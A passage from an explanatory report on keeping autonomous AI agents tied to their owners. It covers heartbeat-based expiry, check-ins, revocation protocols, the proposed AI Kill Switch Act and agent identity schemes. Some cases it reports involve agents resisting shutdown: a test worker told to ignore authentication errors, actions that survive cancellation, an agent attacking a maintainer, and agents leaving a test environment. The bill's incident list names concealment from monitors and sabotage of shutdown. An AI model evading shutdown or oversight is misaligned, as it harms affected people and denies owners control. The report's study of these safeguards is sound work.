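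Deochake also tested the protocol with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Deochake killed the parent of five worker agents that were continuously calling tools. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the next 44.7 seconds, and the tokens still had 3,555 seconds left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls over 11.9 seconds and then stopped, within the 20-second limit. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

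Another worker received an instruction to ignore all authentication errors and keep going. With only guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, it made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, it still tried to continue, but all ten attempts failed.

GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, but this probably matters little, because the refusal happens outside the model. A bigger limitation is that the tools in these tests checked for heartbeats, which many outside services would not do. The benchmarks also ran on a single workstation. The proofs were done by hand, and Deochake leaves checking them by computer to future work.

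### A stolen parent key and a blocked signal

The protocol cannot stop a thief who has the parent's secret heartbeat key, because the thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely. The operator would have to tell every relying party to stop trusting the key, which requires a working connection to each of them. Deochake therefore assumes that the key sits in sealed hardware, and argues that misusing it would then take a physical or similarly specialised attack. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker who controls the parent's program could presumably have the hardware sign heartbeats until somebody shuts the machine down.

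An attacker may instead want to stop an agent that its owner wants to keep running. If nobody can deliver heartbeats for 40 seconds, all the children lose access, and relying parties cannot tell this from a deliberate shutdown. Deochake considers such a freeze unacceptable for critical work, but prefers it to letting a rogue agent continue. The preprint does not cover attacks that flood the network or the relying party.

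Accidental losses cause much less trouble. In a simulation of 100 children with 10% of heartbeats lost at random, relying parties wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, because a child had to miss four heartbeats in a row before it was refused. Cutting W from 30 seconds to 10 raised the figure to 1.11%. These results are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker would block consecutive heartbeats on purpose. An attacker might also set a relying party's clock more than 30 seconds fast, which would make every heartbeat look too old.

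Sending each heartbeat by two independent routes makes blocking harder without changing the exposure window. The parent can also give its children a stock of heartbeats for future intervals, so that they can keep working through an outage. As with a longer credential lifetime, the drawback is that they can also keep acting after the parent stops. An hour's stock lets them do so for up to an hour, unless the operator can reach the relying parties and replace the key.

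### What a heartbeat proves

In Deochake's design, the parent agent produces heartbeats automatically. They show that its program is running and can use its key, but not that a person is paying attention. If the hobbyist's agent had sub-agents, it would keep sending them heartbeats long after she had lost interest. Deochake acknowledges that the protocol relies on a person or another monitoring system to notice a problem and shut the parent down. The total exposure is the time this takes plus the exposure window, and if the agent has been abandoned, people might never notice the problem.

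*Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents across clouds and devices. In one test, two agents received no commands for two hours. The system kept sending heartbeats and renewing network routes, and both agents completed a new task afterwards. This was a success because the test was about availability. But none of that traffic required a person, so the result might have been the same after a much longer absence.

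| Signal | What it proves | How it can outlast the owner's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic message from the owner's computer | A machine is on | Nobody switches the machine off |
| Payment for the server | A bill is paid | A stored card pays every month |
| Reply to a check-in | Somebody, or some program, clicked | A script clicks on schedule |
| Correct answer about the agent's recent work | Somebody may have understood what it did | Another model writes the answer |

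An owner may write such a script for innocent reasons. Suppose the hobbyist has to click a link every week to keep her agent authorised. Before a long holiday, she writes a short program to click it for her and puts it on the same rented server as the agent. If she never removes the program, the agent stays authorised for as long as her card pays for the server, and the records make it look as if she checks in every week.

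An agent that can read its owner's email could also answer a check-in sent there, so the check-in should go to a device or account that the agent cannot reach. Requiring a touch on a hardware key would also defeat a simple script, because somebody has to be physically present, but it would not show that the person had read the check-in.

Another option is to leave automatic activity out of the count. OpenClaw already does this to time out idle sessions. Its timer runs from the last real user or channel message, and scheduled heartbeats do not reset it. The timeout ends the session, not the agent, but a tether could use a similar rule. It would have to count only the owner's messages, since replies from record collectors could otherwise keep the hobbyist's agent running.

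### Evidence on human check-ins

Existing agent programs have little that could serve as a human check-in. OpenClaw encourages the model to ask its user occasionally whether they need anything, but its documentation does not mention stopping the agent if the user doesn't answer. Without such a rule, an agent can even become more active when its user is silent, as in NDTV's story of the sick man whose agents kept sending him messages.

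Company registries often check on the agent instead of its owner. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry with a policy for detecting agents that have gone more than seven days without an evaluation. All the agents in its trial met the deadline. But a script can run such evaluations, as one did when the registry first tested its six agents, so an agent that still works can keep scoring well after nobody wants it anymore.

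Surapani and colleagues would tie approval to changes in an agent's tools. The owner approves a fixed list of tools at the start. If an agent with access to a calendar later gains access to email or payments, or if a provider changes a tool's description, somebody has to approve the agent again. Having a specific change to review may make the owner less likely to approve without reading. However, an abandoned agent whose tools never change would never trigger a review, so the method can only supplement a regular check-in.

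There seems to be little direct evidence on how carefully owners would read a check-in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires people to be able to monitor and override agents, which is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and people have a limited understanding of how the agents reach decisions. Clicking to confirm a weekly check-in requires far less, and even the neglectful operator in the matplotlib case could easily have done it while his agent was attacking a stranger.

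A better prompt might list whom the agent had contacted and what it had spent, and ask the owner to choose which activities should continue. Answering it could still become routine, but an owner who was paying some attention would have a chance to notice a problem.

### Setting a weekly check-in

Suppose the hobbyist's agent sends her a check-in every Monday and stops after three misses in a row. While she still wants the agent, she misses each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The probability that she misses any given three in a row is

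0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

If she abandons the agent, it stops three weeks after the last check-in she answered. She could lose interest at any point in the week after that answer, so the agent runs unattended for between two and three weeks. Other limits would give the following results.

| Misses in a row before stopping | Chance of stopping an attentive owner's agent within a year | Average time until this happens | Time from last answer to stop if abandoned |
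|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 20 weeks | 1 week |
| 2 | 11% | 8 years | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 0.6% | About 160 years | 3 weeks |

Stopping an agent after three missed weekly check-ins instead of one would let an abandoned agent run two weeks longer, but would prevent nearly all false stops. A service with 1,000 attentive owners would still wrongly stop about six agents a year. Daily check-ins with the same three-miss limit would stop an abandoned agent within three days, but the owner would have to answer seven times as many prompts, and the yearly chance of a false stop would rise to about 4%.

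These figures depend heavily on the misses being independent, and often they won't be. An owner who misses one Monday because she is in hospital will probably miss the next, and a spam filter that catches the first check-in is likely to catch all three. If each miss made the following one 50% likely, the chance of missing a given three in a row would be 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%, which is a hundred times higher than if the misses were independent.

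Sending reminders by a different route would help with the spam filter, and letting the owner announce an absence in advance would help with holidays. For a sudden illness, which neither measure covers, she could name a second person to answer on her behalf. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard goes further by letting people inherit an agent whose owner has died or abandoned it. A stand-in lowers the risk of a false stop, but someone who barely knows the agent may keep approving it out of politeness after the hobbyist has lost interest.

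## Revocation: withdrawing authority on command

Revocation needs somebody to act, unlike expiry, which ends an agent's authority if nobody does anything. If the hobbyist's agent starts sending abusive emails, she can withdraw its authority the same afternoon instead of waiting for its credentials to expire. But she has to notice the abuse and be entitled to cancel the credentials, and the cancellation has to reach every service that accepts them.

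Noticing a theft, cancelling the credential and getting services to reject it all take time. Suppose a thief copies a 24-hour credential as soon as the agent receives it. The agent's owner notices after three hours and takes another hour to work out how to cancel it. Services may keep accepting it for up to six more hours, so the thief can use it for at most ten hours instead of 24. A 15-minute credential would have expired before the owner noticed the theft, but a refresh token with no end date would have worked until the owner acted. Revocation therefore matters most for long-lived credentials.

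### Lists, status checks and token revocation

A certificate issuer can publish a revocation list, a signed file that identifies the certificates it has withdrawn before they expire. Relying parties download the list regularly and reject any certificate on it. They can check certificates against their copy even while the issuer is offline, but a relying party with yesterday's list will accept a certificate that the issuer revoked this morning.

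In an online status check, the relying party asks the issuer about a certificate when an agent presents it, and the issuer returns a signed answer. The answer is more current than a revocation list, but each check takes time and depends on the issuer's server. The issuer also learns which services the agent uses and when. Relying parties can reuse a stored answer for a while, but this brings back some of the delay in learning about revocations that comes with a list.

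OAuth has a standard request that a program can send to the authorisation server to revoke a particular token. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that this invalidates the token at the authorisation server, but the effect elsewhere depends on how each service checks tokens. If the hobbyist's mail server checks every token with the authorisation server, it will refuse the revoked one at the next request. If it checks only the token's signature and end date, it will accept the token until it expires.

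Which token she revokes also matters. Revoking only the access token has almost no effect, because the program can use its refresh token to get a new access token. If she revokes only the refresh token, the agent could keep its access for up to an hour.

### Why web browsers accept certificates they cannot check

When a certificate status check got no answer, browsers came to fail open and accept the certificate. Failing closed would have blocked working sites whenever their issuer had an outage. It could also have blocked hotel Wi-Fi login pages, which often have to load before a device can reach anything else, including the issuer's server. Users would probably have blamed the browser and switched to a less strict one.

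This made the check nearly useless against a capable attacker. Someone who has stolen a website's certificate and secret key usually has to intercept a victim's connection to use them, and can then also block the status check. Engineers have since turned to other methods, including short certificate lifetimes and revocation lists that browser makers compile and send to their users. A website can also fetch a signed status answer in advance and present it with its certificate.

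A company that accepts agents has a better connection than a laptop in a hotel, so it should find it easier to refuse agents whenever it can't check for revocation. But it has a similar commercial incentive to let them in. A record shop that refused agents during every outage would lose sales to shops that accepted them, while the cost of accepting a revoked agent might fall on the cardholder.

### What a revoked token leaves behind

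Even if every relying party refuses a revoked token, what the agent did before revocation can still have effects. The agent may have used the token to obtain other tokens, start sub-agents or schedule jobs. A service may have cached its decision to grant the agent access, or accepted an order that it will complete without checking the token again.

Zhu and Wang's counterexample involves a remote worker shared by two sources of authority. Imagine that this worker is a purchasing program that buys records for the hobbyist and a friend. The hobbyist's agent reserves a recording at a shop and adds an instruction to buy it to the program's queue. She then shuts her agent down, receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees that its program has exited. But the instruction is still in the queue, so the purchasing program can complete the sale.

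Shutting down the purchasing program would stop the sale, but it would also stop the friend's purchases. If the program keeps running, it might carry out the hobbyist's order using the friend's permission. Zhu and Wang propose blocking everything that relies on the hobbyist's authority. The order can then go ahead only if the friend's authority is sufficient by itself and the system makes a new decision to use it.

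Authority is harder to revoke when it has passed through a long chain of delegation. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a companion paper, covers agents that change their own code and then replace or copy themselves. If an owner revokes an agent while one of its descendants is offline, the descendant may keep a stored grant that a later generation can present. Restoring an old copy of an agent can also bring back permissions its owner had withdrawn. Zhu and Wang propose recording each revocation against the whole line of descent, having services check that record before every protected action, and treating a restored copy as a new agent that needs its own authorisation.

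Stopping an agent's program may not stop its actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in common agent frameworks, actions can still take effect after an operator cancels a run or the run times out.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for showing that a withdrawn source of authority can no longer cause anything new to happen. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, such as the hobbyist's approval of her agent, and the system numbers its successive versions. Revocation works as follows:

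1. **Cut.** A permanent ledger retires the current version of the root. Nobody can issue or pass on authority under that version any more, but work that already has authority can continue for now.
2. **Search.** The system finds the tokens, tasks, queued messages, timers and reservations that rely on the retired version. It checks whether any of them can continue under another root.
3. **Fence.** Each service that carries out actions starts refusing requests under the retired version. It also issues a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before the fence was in place.
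4. **Messages in transit.** Every message between services needs a record of its sending and a record of its outcome. Otherwise, one service could report an empty outbox just before sending an order, and another an empty inbox just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, but the order would still be live.
5. **Verdict.** Each service signs a report on its own part, and a verifier combines the reports.

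If the evidence is complete and no new action is possible under the old authority, the verdict is quiescent. If the verifier finds something still live, such as an open task or an undelivered message, the verdict is not quiescent. If it finds nothing live but evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is indeterminate. A controller therefore cannot declare success just because it has seen no activity for an hour.

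Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases. In five of them, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the controller intervened. In the two that used only cancellation, the worker acknowledged the cancellation but the action still went through. The action also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. In the two cases with both a cut and a fence, the service refused the action. In other cases, the fence still worked after a restart and against a process that had started with out-of-date records. Two cases with missing evidence correctly produced indeterminate verdicts.

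All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang specified in advance, and a separately written checker confirmed this. The checker also rejected all 44 records that they altered to break the protocol's rules. This is good evidence that a fence can stop an action that cancellation misses. But Zhu and Wang chose both the cases and the expected outcomes, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its design. The tests ran locally without outside services, and the actions were harmless entries in a record.

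The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checks of participating services. It does not undo actions a service accepted before its fence was in place. If a service offers no reliable way to inspect, block or time out its work, the verdict may remain indeterminate forever.

That would probably be the usual verdict for the hobbyist's agent, because the email company, the card issuer and dozens of small record shops would all have to take part. The protocol looks more practical within a company that controls most of the services its agents use.

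### Who may revoke

Four parties might withdraw some or all of an agent's authority. They differ in what they can reach and in what would make them act.

| Who | What they can withdraw | What might prompt them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Any credential she remembers and can cancel | Her own attention |
| Model provider | Access to the model | Misuse of the model, unpaid bills |
| Relying party | Access to its own service | Complaints, unusual activity |
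| State | Whatever it can order others to withdraw | Serious harm, security concerns |

The owner can withdraw more of the agent's access than anyone else can, provided she has kept track of its credentials. A model provider can stop the agent's planning by refusing her API key, but jobs already queued at other services can still run. If the agent can switch between several providers, as the one in the matplotlib case could, losing one may not stop it.

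A state usually has to act through another party, and the result can be much broader than it intended. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. An agent that depended on Fable 5 would have lost its model during the suspension, whether or not its owner was attentive.

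### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would give the federal government a general power to order such shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year.

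Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would have 90 days after enactment to issue the rules. It would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

DHS could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

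- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

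None of these count if they occur during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, or during other structured testing. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

DHS would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. According to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order, so the government would not hold a switch itself. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then verify.

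A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force. The request would fail if DHS did not decide within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost as much as the system earned in a year.

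Supporters say the bill would fill a legal gap. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a powerful system that escapes human control. Lieu argues that the government needs a clear legal process for ordering a shutdown.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports objections from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal immediately with a cyber intrusion, and more likely that the government would misuse the power. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

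Thierer is probably right about speed, because DHS would have to learn of an incident, assess it and consult others while the attack continued. But a company required to maintain a shutdown capability could use it without waiting for an order. His worry about a legal minimum is justified only if companies now compete to build better shutdown controls, and it is unclear how much they do.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, so the exclusion for structured testing might have applied, as Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) note. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that these agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion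 still applied.

On 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended in early January. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but considers the timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government.

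### The bill and the hobbyist's agent

The hobbyist would not be a covered entity in either version of her setup. She earns no revenue from the model, does not offer it to anyone else and uses it for personal purposes.

In the rented version, the bill would probably cover a large model provider. The provider would have to be able to suspend her account, for instance if she broke its terms of service. But the bill would not require it to look for abandoned agents, and DHS could not issue an order without a covered incident. It would be hard to argue that her agent was out of control, because it is still pursuing the goal she gave it, even if she no longer wants the recordings.

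In the home version, no provider could carry out an order. The developer of the weights might be a covered entity because of a hosted service it runs, but shutting down that service would not affect the hobbyist's copy. The bill requires DHS to consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions, but changing the definitions would not recall copies already downloaded. If DHS decided that the duty to be able to stop a system included downloaded copies, covered developers could not comply, which might discourage them from publishing the weights of their largest models.

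### When the owner is absent

An owner who has lost interest won't revoke an agent's authority, so someone else must have the power and a reason to do it. The collectors who receive emails from the hobbyist's agent are the most likely to notice it. They can complain to the email company, which can close the agent's email account but cannot cut off its card or server.

The hobbyist could also give a friend the power to revoke all the agent's credentials. This is safer than having the friend answer check-ins for her, because a friend who can only revoke cannot extend the agent's authority.

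Anyone with this power needs a rule for using it, since a silent owner may just be ill and a rival collector might make false complaints. A sensible first step would be a suspension that the owner can reverse. For example, the email company could check complaints against its own records, block the agent's outgoing mail and write to the hobbyist. If she did not reply within 30 days, it could close the account.

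The company can write to the agent's owner only if it knows who she is. If it has only the agent's email address, its warning will go to the agent.

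## Identity schemes that bind agents to owners

To warn the hobbyist about her agent, the email company needs a way to reach her that does not go through the agent. Researchers and governments have proposed identity schemes that could provide one, but they use "agent identity" for at least three kinds of information. An identifier shows which running agent sent a message. A binding links the agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. A permission record lists what that person or organisation allowed the agent to do.

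An agent can have an identifier, a known owner or proof of authorisation without having the other two. If a hobbyist runs two copies of her agent, identifiers let a record shop tell which copy placed an order, but not who owns it. If the shop learns her name, it still doesn't know whether she authorised a $400 purchase.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token contains an identifier for the running agent, the account of the user who delegated the work, and permission to read and draft mail and view a calendar. It expires after 24 hours. The user appears only as "user_456", so anyone who wants to contact the user has to go through the company that issued the token, which might know only an email address.

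Most companies have much less than this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If ten agents share a key, a service can't tell which of them misbehaved, and cancelling the key cuts off all ten.

### Identifying a running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID consists of a unique identifier and attributes such as past incidents, test results or the identifiers of other agents the instance has started. An investigator who found a sub-agent sending abuse could use these identifiers to trace the agent that created it and any others that agent had started.

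A relying party needs to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and the issuer's digital signature protects against forgery. To stop an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, Chan and colleagues suggest using existing standards that tie a digital object to specific content.

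The chat-session definition fits the hobbyist's agent badly, because each hourly run might count as a new instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes the agent's history, tools and memory. Under it, all the runs could belong to one agent.

Who issues the ID also matters. The 2024 proposal is mainly for companies that run AI systems for users. In the home version of her setup, the hobbyist runs the system herself, so she would issue her own agent's ID and nobody else would vouch for it. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mostly with systems that make payments or contact people. A payment service might slow down agents without IDs, but they think it should still let those agents in. They also think an ID should perhaps identify the user only when the stakes are high.

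### Linking the agent to a person

Chan and colleagues (2025) define identity binding as authenticating the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. Similarly, a record shop would not need to see the hobbyist's name as long as an authorised body could look it up. The binding could also name others who share responsibility, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work.

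Either step can be weak. A bank has to establish its customer's legal identity, but many online services have only a username. If the link is in metadata attached to the agent's output, somebody can remove it. Chan and colleagues therefore consider having a trusted intermediary hold the identity and reveal it when necessary, much as internet providers give subscriber details to criminal investigators.

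In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an AI's actions and a human "thin" identity. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with coherent goals. In their fictional example, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI visits because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The decision to connect this way came from an AI with a plausible name and build number, but nobody claims that AI, and the FBI can't tell which AI to penalise even though it knows whose house it is.

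The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that identifiable humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a digital certificate so that it could be traced to the owners. Thick identity would then come from incentives. AIs need money and computing power, which the A-corp would hold, so the AIs in charge would share control only with others that had the same goals. An A-corp whose AIs chose badly would eventually run out of resources.

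A tether mainly needs thin identity, because thin identity leads to a person who can stop the agent. An A-corp might still help when that person doesn't respond, since a court could penalise the A-corp directly. But an A-corp with its own income could keep running for years without an attentive owner. The argument from competition concerns the long run, so it offers little to someone harmed by a badly run A-corp in its first year. The A-corp scheme would need new law, and Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

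### Recording what the owner allowed

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets one company confirm a user's identity to another. The hobbyist would sign in with an identity provider, register her agent there and sign a statement of what it may do. A record shop could then check three tokens.

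| Token | What it contains | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the hobbyist | The identity provider issues and signs it |
| Agent ID token | The agent's identifier and perhaps its abilities and limits | The hobbyist registers the agent with the provider and controls its keys |
| Delegation token | The agent's permissions, conditions such as an end date or a revocation address, and references to the other two tokens | The hobbyist issues and signs it |

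The shop would check that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a properly registered agent, and then that the purchase falls within the agent's permissions. The hobbyist signs the token, so the agent cannot give itself a larger budget unless it has access to her signing key.

South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce these permissions. In their example, a user writes that an agent may work with one project's folders but not financial ones. A language model turns this into precise rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. They consider plain-language instructions alone too unreliable, because a phrase such as "private emails" has no fixed meaning and an attacker may trick the model.

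The scheme has several weaknesses as a way to tie an agent to its owner. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers needed access to continue while the user was absent. An agent's access can therefore also continue after its owner abandons it. To prevent this, a delegation token needs an expiry date, like any other credential, and a replacement that only the owner can sign. The user's verified identity may also be only an email account. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but has no standard way to verify a longer chain. If the hobbyist's agent starts a sub-agent that uses another company's purchasing program, the shop may be unable to trace the order back to her.

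### What China is building

China has built a national identity system for agents. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it before its public launch, which was scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. They include the system's architect and staff of the institutions that operate it, and they report no data on how it performs in use. If the hobbyist lived in China, it would work as follows:

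1. She proves her identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number for her but not her name.
2. The centre issues her a digital identifier. She goes through this check only once, however many agents she runs.
3. She installs a connector program where her agent runs and registers the agent's public key. The centre issues a credential that links the key to her identifier.
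4. When a service demands proof, the connector generates a new one from the credential. The service learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who it is. It keeps the proof as a record.
5. To trace the agent, a legal authority first compels the centre to hand over the reference number and then compels the ministry to match it to a name.

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding, because neither body alone can connect an agent to a person. The registry that manages China's internet domains also gives each agent a public address that looks like an email address. Companies go through a similar process, but the check uses national data on registered organisations.

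The agent and its connector run on the owner's machine or cloud account, so the system does not depend on a hosting company. It could therefore cover the home version of the hobbyist's agent, but only if she chose to register it. Binding is voluntary under current Chinese law, and services can decide whether to require it.

### Estonia's plan and the standards bodies

On 17 June 2026 the Estonian government announced that it would develop "AI ID codes". According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a person or company could, for example, restrict an agent to viewing data or hold it to a financial limit. The announcement followed an advisory board decision that the prime minister supported. It set out a plan but created no legal duty.

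A related project by the Estonian Information System Authority, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, deals with how public services would check such permissions. It has a budget of one million euros and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It treats retrieving information, taking an action and obtaining a signature separately, so permission to look up a record would not imply permission to change it. Owners would also be able to withdraw permissions. As of October 2026, the detailed design was not settled, and it will depend on testing with one selected public service.

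Standards bodies were also at an early stage. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on agent identity that gave no guidance on implementation. NIST's wider initiative on agent standards also has identity on its agenda. At the IETF, individual contributors had submitted a draft architecture that combines existing standards and covers an agent's whole life cycle, but its security sections were unfinished. Meanwhile, agent platforms and security products increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which will make it harder for one service to recognise another's agents.

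*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is also guidance, recommends unique identifiers for agents, with time-limited credentials that an agent cannot transfer.

### If the owner dies, sells the agent or closes the company

| Scheme | Whose identity it establishes | What can end the agent's standing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | The agent's; sometimes the user's | Depends on the issuer | Research proposal |
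| Identity binding | A person's or company's | Depends on who holds the link | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | The user's, as far as the identity provider checks | An end date or revocation | Research proposal |
| A-corp | The human owners' | Running out of resources; legal action | Proposal that needs new law |
| China's system | A person's, by face check, or a registered organisation's | Revocation | Built, voluntary |
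| Estonia's AI ID codes | The person or organisation represented | Withdrawal of permission | Government plan |

If the hobbyist dies, a delegation token that only she can renew will lapse at its end date. The Chinese credential might last longer, because she does the face check only once and the connector generates later proofs without her. Her agent could presumably keep proving that a verified person was behind it until somebody revoked the credential. A government could check the register of deaths, but it would still need a rule for whether the agent should stop at once or pass to an heir.

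If the owner sells the agent to another collector and hands over the server and all the keys, complaints about the buyer's use of it will still come to her unless she cancels the old binding. The Singapore Consensus would prevent the agent from transferring its own credentials, but here the owner transfers them. It also recommends a fresh check when somebody changes an agent or its model, for example by fine-tuning. Requiring one for a change of owner would make sense too, although the scheme would have to rely on the buyer or the seller to report the sale.

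A scheme that verifies companies against an official register could use the same register to detect when a company dissolves. The A-corp separates the agent's legal existence from any one person's, so an heir or buyer could take over the owner's interest, as with an ordinary company. The register would then list the new owner, who may never have wanted an agent.

The Singapore Consensus leaves much of this to the organisations involved. If an agent outlives the session in which a user authorised it, these organisations should decide whether its credentials expire, transfer or need new authorisation. Expiry seems the safest default, because it works even when nobody reports the change.

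### Nominal owners and borrowed credentials

A binding can be genuine and still name the wrong person. Somebody who wants to avoid responsibility could pay or coerce another person to register an agent, or steal that person's identity. He et al. call the person whose identity is used a straw principal. They expect the problem to arise in China because other real-name systems have produced black markets in verified accounts. Checking each person only once makes it worse, since a single recruit can register any number of agents. Investigators would then find a real person who had perhaps never used the agent and could not pay for the damage. Repeating the face check for every agent would make this harder, but a paid recruit could return for each check.

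A thief who copies the hobbyist's agent along with its secret key can also, without her knowledge, sign messages that appear to come from her agent. He et al. argue that nobody can frame an innocent owner, because an attacker cannot forge a binding. But they treat theft of the owner's keys as outside the scope of their design, and stealing them is probably the easier way to frame her. The Singapore Consensus recommends that cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted environment so that stolen copies do not work elsewhere. An agent on the hobbyist's own computer would not have this protection.

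Sub-agents routinely borrow credentials. In the Chinese system, those that share their parent's connector also share its key, so their signatures are identical. A trace leads to the right owner but cannot show which agent acted. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The limitation matters less for stopping all the agents than for finding out what went wrong.

### What identity would have changed in the matplotlib case

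The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 came forward only anonymously, and the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown. Each kind of identity scheme would have helped with a different part of the problem.

An identifier could have confirmed that the same agent submitted the code and published the post. It would not have shown whether a person wrote the post, because whoever controls an agent's key can use it to sign anything. The agent also used several model providers, so an ID issued by one of them would have covered only part of its work. GitHub or another outside party would have needed to issue an ID that covered all of it.

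A binding would have given GitHub or an intermediary somebody to contact on the first day. That might have shortened the six days the agent kept running, but the operator already knew about the dispute. In a statement that Shambaugh published on his blog, the operator says that the agent reported the negative feedback and that the only reply was "you should act more professional". Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. The threat of being named or sued might have persuaded the operator more than a polite message would.

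A delegation token would have shown what the operator permitted. The operator says the agent had instructions to fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. A broad permission to publish blog posts would have covered the attack. A permission limited to submitting code could have prevented it, but only if the blog's host had checked the token before accepting the post.

An A-corp would have had a named owner and perhaps some assets, so Shambaugh could have sued it. Under the Chinese system, he would have had to persuade a legal authority to trace the agent to its operator, and it is unclear whether one insulting post would have been enough. Estonia's project concerns public services, so it would probably have made no difference on GitHub.

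Identifying the owner does not stop the agent in any of these schemes. The operator still has to shut it down, or a service has to refuse it. GitHub could have suspended the account without knowing who was behind it, but Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete it so that the public record would survive. The Chinese system has a separate mechanism for blocking all of a person's agents without revealing that person's name, after which services would reject the agents at the next check. Only authorised government agencies may request this, and He and colleagues say it is unsettled which agencies qualify and how an owner could appeal. Requiring identification for access can strengthen the binding, but only if services are willing to turn unidentified agents away.

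### The privacy objection

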